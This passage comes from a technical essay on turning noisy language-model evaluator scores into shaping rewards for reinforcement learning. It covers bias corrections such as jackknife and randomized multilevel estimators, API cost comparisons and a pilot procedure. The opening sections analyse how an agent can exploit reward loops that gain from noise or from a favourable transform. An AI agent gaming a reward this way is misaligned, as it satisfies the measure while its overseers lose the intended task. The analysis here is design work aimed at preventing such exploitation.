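They also argue that this version preserves the optimal policies, because the extra return from a turn onward depends only on the previous maximum and the final one. But the agent's later actions affect the final maximum, so an agent could prefer a worse policy that passes through a more promising text. The total extra return is limited here because the potential has no sampling noise. With noisy scores, the maximum would keep rising as the agent collected more of them. For equally good states and normal noise, the highest score is on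 average 1.5σ above the mean with 10 scores and 2.2σ above it with 50. *Unbiased Monte Carlo for Optimization and Functions of Expectations via Multi-Level Randomization* (Blanchet and Glynn, 2015) discusses the same upward bias in simulation studies that pick the best of several systems by its average result.

A transform that treats gains and losses alike, such as keeping only the sign of the difference, gives zero average reward for moving between equally good states, but it can still reward loops. Suppose a loop has three steps that each raise the true score by 0.3 and one that lowers it by 0.9. Without noise, the signs add up to 3 − 1 = 2 per loop. With one score per state and σ = 1, the average total is only 0.03, because the noise makes the expected sign almost proportional to the true difference. Averaging ten scores per state raises it to 0.54, so more precise scores make this design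 easier to exploit.

ForkGRPO's factor for shrinking uncertain differences would favor the opposite loop if an engineer applied it to shaping rewards. With eight continuations, a gain of 0.3 keeps 59% of its size, while a loss of 0.1 keeps only 14%. A loop of one large step forward and three small steps back therefore earns 0.14. To reduce the influence of noise safely, the program should shrink the potentials before taking their difference.

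### Correcting the bias

A biased potential still preserves the optimal policies if the program transforms each state's score consistently. A correction is useful only if the bias makes the guidance noticeably worse. The correction that takes the least computation is to average the K scores before transforming them, which divides the bias by about K. For a direct score, the read-out removes the sampling noise and therefore the bias. If the evaluator reasons first, the variance between reasoning texts still causes some bias.

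The next step is to estimate the bias and subtract it. One can replace φ by X̄ and σ² by the sample variance s², and subtract g″(X̄)s²/(2K). A jackknife does the same without derivatives by comparing estimates from samples of different sizes. In its simplest form, the program splits the K scores into two halves with averages X̄₁ and X̄₂ and returns

2g(X̄) − ½[g(X̄₁) + g(X̄₂)].

Each half-sample estimate has about twice the bias of the full-sample estimate, so the correction cancels most of it. For the sigmoid at 2 with four scores, the size of the bias falls from 0.010 to less than 0.001. But the method cannot handle log 0, and it works poorly at a kink. If a program rewards only positive differences, the bias for equally good states shrinks as 1/√K instead of 1/K. With ten scores per state, the correction lowers this bias only from 0.18σ to 0.10σ.

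#### Randomized multilevel estimators

Blanchet and Glynn remove the bias entirely, including the part that a jackknife leaves behind. Their method starts from the fact that g(φ) equals the mean of g for one score, plus the change from one score to two, plus the change from two to four, and so on forever. The program picks one of these changes at random and weights it to stand for all of them:

1. Draw a whole number N, which equals n with probability p(n) = r(1 − r)ⁿ.
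2. Request 2^(N+1) scores and compute Δ, which is g of their average minus the mean of g over the two halves.
3. Request one more score X and return g(X) + Δ/p(N).

Dividing by p(N) compensates for how rarely each change is picked, so the mean is exactly g(φ). The parameter r must lie between ½ and ¾, because a smaller value makes the expected number of scores infinite and a larger one makes the variance infinite. The theorem in the 2015 paper gives the range as ¼ to ½, which contradicts the paper's own derivation. Blanchet and Glynn recommend r = 1 − 2^(−3/2), or about 0.65. With that value, the method needs about 5.4 scores per state on average, but about one state in 180 needs more than 60.

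Removing the bias increases the variance. For the sigmoid at 2 with σ = 1, the variance is about 0.021. Averaging five scores and then applying the sigmoid gives a mean squared error, including bias, of about 0.0026, which is roughly one eighth as large. Blanchet, Chen and Glynn (2015), in *Unbiased Monte Carlo Computation of Smooth Functions of Expectations via Taylor Expansions*, describe a related method as mainly of theoretical interest for a single quantity, because it typically increases the variance.

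The multilevel method also needs a smooth function. The 2015 conditions require g to have two continuous derivatives near φ and to grow no faster than a straight line. *Unbiased Multilevel Monte Carlo* (Blanchet, Glynn and Pei, 2019) relaxes the first condition to a sufficiently smooth first derivative. Neither set of conditions covers log 0 or the positive part of a difference at a tie. At a tie, the changes shrink too slowly for any choice of p(n) to keep both the variance and the expected computation finite. This matters because a tie is where the agent can earn reward from noise alone. *When are Unbiased Monte Carlo Estimators More Preferable than Biased Ones?* (2024) also describes a truncated version, which has a small bias.

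For logarithms and reciprocals, Chopin, Crucinio and Singh (2024), in *Towards a turnkey approach to unbiased Monte Carlo estimation of smooth functions*, cut off a Taylor series at a random point and give later terms more weight, because they are included less often. Their variance is finite only if the center of the series, x₀, satisfies

σ²/x₀² + (φ/x₀ − 1)² < 1

and the cut-off usually comes late enough. The first version they analyze wastes samples, so they reuse every sample in every term, which lets the variance fall toward zero as the average sample size grows. They warn that some earlier unbiased estimators of a logarithm can have infinite variance. An estimator like that is a poor choice for a shaping reward, where one extreme value can undo many good updates.

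#### How to divide the calls

Without an unbiased method, more visits cannot make up for a small K. In *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators*, Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2017) study the general case, where a program averages a transformed quantity over N cases, such as states or transitions, and estimates the quantity in each case from K samples. They prove that the mean squared error shrinks at the rate 1/N + 1/K² if g is smooth. The 1/K² term is the square of the bias formula, with the largest possible curvature in place of g″(φ). If g has kinks, their guarantee weakens to 1/N + 1/K, which matches the slower decline of the bias at a tie.

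Suppose a fixed total of T = NK calls is split across N states with K scores each. For a smooth function, the best split makes N proportional to K², for example 100 states with 10 scores each, and the error shrinks as T^(−2/3). For a function with kinks, N should be proportional to K, and the guaranteed rate is only T^(−1/2). For a linear function, one score per state is enough, and the error shrinks at the usual rate of 1/T. The ordinary shaping reward is linear in the scores, so a program that leaves it untransformed can use every call on a new state without adding bias.

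## What does each method cost, and which suits a given budget?

The earlier comparisons counted scores as if each took the same amount of compute. Most of the compute for a one-token score goes into reading the state description, which only has to be done once, so repeating the score adds little. Most of the compute for a reasoned score goes into writing the reasoning, so each repeat takes almost as much as the first.

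### One prompt, many answers

A language model first processes the prompt, which contains the instructions and the state description, and then writes its answer one token at a time. The server can keep its intermediate results for the prompt and start any number of answers from them. Suppose the prompt has L tokens, each answer has A tokens, and the prices per token are c_in for input and c_out for output. Then K scores cost

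C(K) = c_in L + K c_out A.

Commercial providers also charge extra to store the prompt on the first request, then a reduced rate to read it on each later one. If storing costs w times the input price and reading costs h times that price, the first term becomes c_in L(w + (K − 1)h).

GPT-6 Luna, a small model for high-volume tasks, costs $0.10 per million input tokens, $0.01 per million cached input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, sets the price of storing a prompt for 30 minutes at 1.25 times the input price. The next table uses these rates to give the cost of scoring 1,000 states with a 2,000-token prompt.

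| Length of each answer | One score | Ten scores, no caching | Ten scores, cached prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | $0.20 | $2.03 | $0.46 |
| 500 tokens | $0.45 | $4.50 | $2.93 |
| 2,000 tokens | $1.20 | $12.00 | $10.43 |

With caching, ten short scores cost 2.2 times as much as one, and ten answers of 2,000 tokens cost 8.7 times as much as one. On the engineer's own server, where reading the cache is free, the first formula gives ratios of 1.1 and 8.5.

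The same pattern holds for larger models, because their output tokens also cost five times as much as their input tokens. GPT-6.2 Sol costs 20 times as much as Luna, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 and $40, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same prices for that model. A cached input token costs 10% of the usual input price for Luna, 5% for Sol and Astra, and 2.5% for Fable 5.2.

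Caching saves money even with one score per state if the prompt starts with the parts that never change. If 1,700 of the 2,000 tokens are instructions and the last 300 describe the state, the cost of 1,000 short scores falls from $0.20 to $0.05.

A program that can wait for its scores, such as one scoring a stored collection of states, pays even less. OpenAI takes 30% off for Luna and several other models if a request may take up to two hours, and 40% if it may take up to eight. Anthropic charged half price for batch processing of its earlier 5.1 models. An agent that needs each reward before its next update can't use these discounts.

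Time may be a tighter limit than money. If the evaluator generates 50 tokens a second, a 500-token answer takes ten seconds, and a million steps in sequence would take 116 days. Requesting ten answers at once hardly lengthens the wait, so averaging them raises the cost much more than the running time. Shortening the run requires shorter answers or many copies of the environment running in parallel.

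### What each method requires

| Method | What the program needs |
|---|---|
| Averaging | Text output that varies between calls |
| Read-out | Token probabilities at the position of the score |
| Shared token noise | Control of the sampler |
| Shared rubric or wording | Text output |

The strongest commercial models often don't provide token probabilities. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 without log probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities) or custom temperatures. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, requests may include these only when reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra have that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. The guide does not cover GPT-6.2.

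With these models, the read-out is therefore mainly useful for direct scores. To get a read-out after reasoning, an engineer can set the effort to "none" and ask the model to reason in its visible answer. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, don't have this restriction.

A test request is worthwhile before designing a system around token probabilities, because the model may not return them. OpenAI's API reference lists an option to include them with the output text, but users in a developer-forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, found that support differed between GPT-5 models. With one combination of settings, a GPT-5.1 request succeeded but returned no probabilities.

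Services that return probabilities usually limit them to the 20 most likely tokens. *Auditing the Judge* (November 2026) tested the effect of this limit on yes-or-no verdicts about mathematics answers from three open models. It measured the chance that a correct answer gets a higher probability of "yes" than an incorrect one. The limit changed this chance by less than 0.0001, because the verdict tokens were almost always among those 20.

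In the same tests, Qwen2.5 7B's chance of ranking a correct school mathematics answer above an incorrect one was 0.87 using the probability of "yes" and 0.58 using a single sampled verdict. However, between 68% and 96% of the probabilities were within 0.02 of 0 or 1. If an evaluator were equally certain about whether an agent had reached its goal, the potential would stay nearly flat until the end, so shaping needs a question about how much progress the agent has made.

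In practice, shared token noise requires an open-weight model. The GPT-6 guide does not mention seeds, and services that accept a seed still don't let the engineer choose the random number for each position or restart the sequence at each field of a form. An engineer running the model on their own server can do both with a few lines of code, and most shaping programs don't need the slower serving modes that make output reproducible.

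Shared rubrics work with any model. OpenAI's Decisions API, generally available with Luna since October 22, 2026, accepts up to 400 questions per request and discounts cached shared input. A program could describe a state once and ask for its score under a dozen rubrics. Averaging repeated answers there helps only if asking the same question twice in one request can give different answers, so an engineer should check that first.

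### The running example in tokens

In the running example, a step forward raises the expected score by 0.3 and each score has a standard deviation of 1. The next table shows how many scores per state each method needs for the shaping reward to have the right sign 95% of the time. It assumes a 2,000-token prompt, 500-token reasoned answers and Luna's prices with caching. The read-out removes 20% of the variance, as assumed earlier. The figures are illustrative.

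| Method | Scores per state | Output tokens per state | Cost per 1,000 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging reasoned scores | 61 | 30,500 | $16.70 |
| Read-out after reasoning | 49 | 24,500 | $13.46 |
| Shared randomness, ρ = 0.8 | 13 | 6,500 | $3.74 |
| Shared randomness and read-out | about 10 | 5,000 | $2.93 |
| Direct read-out | 1 | 5 | $0.20 |

Over a million steps, averaging would cost $16,700 and the direct read-out about $200. With GPT-6.2 Astra, averaging 61 reasoned scores would cost $1.29 for every state the agent visits.

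The direct read-out has no sampling noise, but its sign may still be right less than 95% of the time. Its accuracy depends entirely on persistent error, which may be larger without reasoning. However, direct scores were more accurate in Wang, Zhang and Choi's single-answer tests, so the direct read-out is worth trying before methods that take more compute.

The savings from shared randomness depend heavily on ρ, which the engineer has to measure. If ρ were 0.3 instead of 0.8, the program would need 43 scores per state, which would cost $11.84 per 1,000 states. The program can keep the number of calls at K per state by drawing K sets of random numbers at the start of an episode and scoring every state with each set.

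The combined method needs 10 scores if ρ stays at 0.8 after the read-out. ρ would probably fall a little, because the final token is easier to couple than a long text. For example, if the final-token errors had a correlation of 0.9, an overall ρ of 0.8 before the read-out would imply a correlation of 0.775 for the reasoning errors, and the combined method would need 11 scores.

### How many scores are worth buying

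A sign accuracy of 95% is a convenient yardstick, but a learner doesn't need scores that accurate, because learning also averages out noise over repeated visits. How many scores to sample depends on the other costs of each step.

Suppose scoring noise contributes 2σ²/K to the variance of each update of a one-step learner, and everything else contributes ω². The number of updates needed for a given precision is proportional to the total variance. Each update costs E + cK, where c is the price of one more score and E covers the rest, including the environment step and storing the prompt. The total cost is therefore proportional to

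(2σ²/K + ω²)(E + cK),

which is smallest at

K = σ√(2E/(cω²)).

With shared randomness, 2σ² becomes 2σ²(1 − ρ), which multiplies the best K by √(1 − ρ).

This example assumes σ = 1 and ω² = 0.5. If a robot's time costs $36 an hour and it makes one move per second, each step costs $0.01. With 500-token answers from Luna, each additional score costs $0.00027, so the best K is about 12, which reduces the total cost to about a third of what it would be with one score per state. Using 61 scores would make the total cost 58% higher than using 12. In a simulator whose steps cost a thousandth of a cent, the best K is only about 2 for reasoned scores, but 6 or 7 for five-token scores, because most of their cost is in the prompt.

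#### Scoring fewer states

Scoring only every fifth state saves many more calls. Five steps forward raise the expected score by 1.5, while the noise in the difference stays the same, so three scores per scored state are enough for a 95% chance of the right sign. That takes 0.6 calls per step instead of 61. In general, scoring every m-th state divides K, the number of scores needed at each scored state, by m² and the number of calls per step by m³, until K reaches 1.

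Between scores, the program keeps the last potential. If the schedule is fixed in advance, each potential is still available when the transition happens, so the 2012 theorem applies. But the agent gets its feedback late and can't tell which of the five actions helped. If a wrong turn and its correction fall between two scored states, the agent gets no signal about either.

### Storing scores and training a small network

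If states recur, the program can store each state's score and reuse it. Suppose a million steps visit only 20,000 different state descriptions. Averaging 61 reasoned scores for each description then costs $334 with Luna, compared with $16,700 without reuse. Storing an average instead of a single score also cuts the share of forward steps with a permanently wrong sign from 42% to 5%.

A stored score is valid only for the evaluator that produced it. Zhang and colleagues label each score with the rubric, model version and settings, so that a change in any of them triggers a new call. They also skip scoring an answer when both models under comparison give it, because its score would cancel in the difference between them. For two small models, this removed 56% and 90% of the scoring inputs left after ordinary caching. In a separate test that also used their method of making answers coincide, it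 cut the total cost of generating and scoring answers by 46% to 51% at about the same precision.

When an action changes nothing, as when an agent walks into a wall, the potentials before and after it are equal, so the program can reuse the earlier score. Precise camera positions or step counts prevent the program from matching the two states' captions, and an engineer can leave these details out if they don't affect progress.

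When descriptions rarely repeat, the program can train a small network to predict the evaluator's score from the state, so that only the training labels require calls to the evaluator. Müller and Kudenko's system used about 5,000 labels for a million steps, or one for every 200. At the token counts used here, 5,000 reasoned answers cost $2.25 with Luna, $45 with GPT-6.2 Sol and $180 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Astra may therefore be affordable for labelling even when the budget is too small to call it at every step.

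As the section on averaging showed, labeling new states usually helps more than labeling the same state repeatedly. The network's mistakes are persistent errors, and they will be worst in states unlike those in its training set. An agent tends to reach such states as it improves, so some of the labeling budget should be kept for states it discovers later. OpenAI no longer offers fine-tuning of its models to new users, so the network has to be the engineer's own or an open-weight model.

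### When a better evaluator is worth more than more samples

Once averaging has reduced the sampling variance to τ², the variance of the persistent error, doubling the number of calls lowers the total error variance by only a quarter. Each further doubling lowers it by less.

Suppose a cheap evaluator has Luna's prices, σ = 1 and τ = 0.5, and an expensive one has GPT-6.2 Sol's prices, σ = 0.5 and τ = 0.2. Both write 500-token answers, and the persistent errors of neighboring states are independent. The expected gain is again 0.3.

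| Evaluator | Scores per state | Sign right | Cost per 1,000 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 1 | 58% | $0.45 |
| Cheap | 10 | 64% | $2.93 |
| Cheap | 100 | 66% | $27.23 |
| Expensive | 1 | 65% | $9.00 |
| Expensive | 10 | 80% | $56.80 |

A hundred scores from the cheap evaluator cost three times as much as one from the expensive evaluator and are barely better. Adding more cheap scores would never raise the accuracy above 66%.

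A constant offset mostly cancels in the shaping reward, so the relevant τ is the part of the error that changes from one state to the next. A better caption or a clearer question may reduce τ at almost no cost, so these are worth trying before a model that costs 20 times as much.

### A pilot and a decision procedure

An engineer can measure most of these quantities in an afternoon. They first choose 20 pairs of successive states in which the agent clearly made progress, spread from the start to the finish of successful attempts. They then score each state 50 times with reasoning, using the same 50 sets of draws for both states in a pair if shared randomness is an option, and take one direct read-out of each state. The 2,000 reasoned answers cost about $0.55 with Luna, $11 with GPT-6.2 Sol and $42 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

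The spread of a state's 50 scores gives σ, and the correlation between the two lists of scores in a pair gives ρ. The average gain over all 20 pairs gives the typical step gain d. In the running example, the standard error of d would be about 0.045 if the scores were independent. Sampling noise alone would give only one or two of the 20 pairs a negative average gain, so a higher count suggests persistent error.

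1. If many good steps still show an average loss after 50 scores, improve the caption, the question or the evaluator, and repeat the pilot. More samples will not fix this.
2. If the direct read-out rises on about as many of the good steps as the averaged reasoned scores do, use it. It costs one short call per state.
3. If reasoning is clearly better, calculate the number of scores needed for a reliable sign, K = 2(1 − ρ)(1.645σ/d)² for γ = 1, with ρ = 0 for independent scores. If this is more than about ten, train a small network on single scores of many states, or score only every few steps.
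4. If the program must use fresh reasoned scores, choose K from the cost formula and fix it before training, because choosing it from the scores themselves can bias the potential. Keep each score until the agent leaves the state.
5. Pay for shared randomness only if the pilot shows a clearly positive ρ and the learner updates from one or a few steps. At λ = 0.95, adding the current state's score back to the advantage estimate removes most of the noise without any extra calls.
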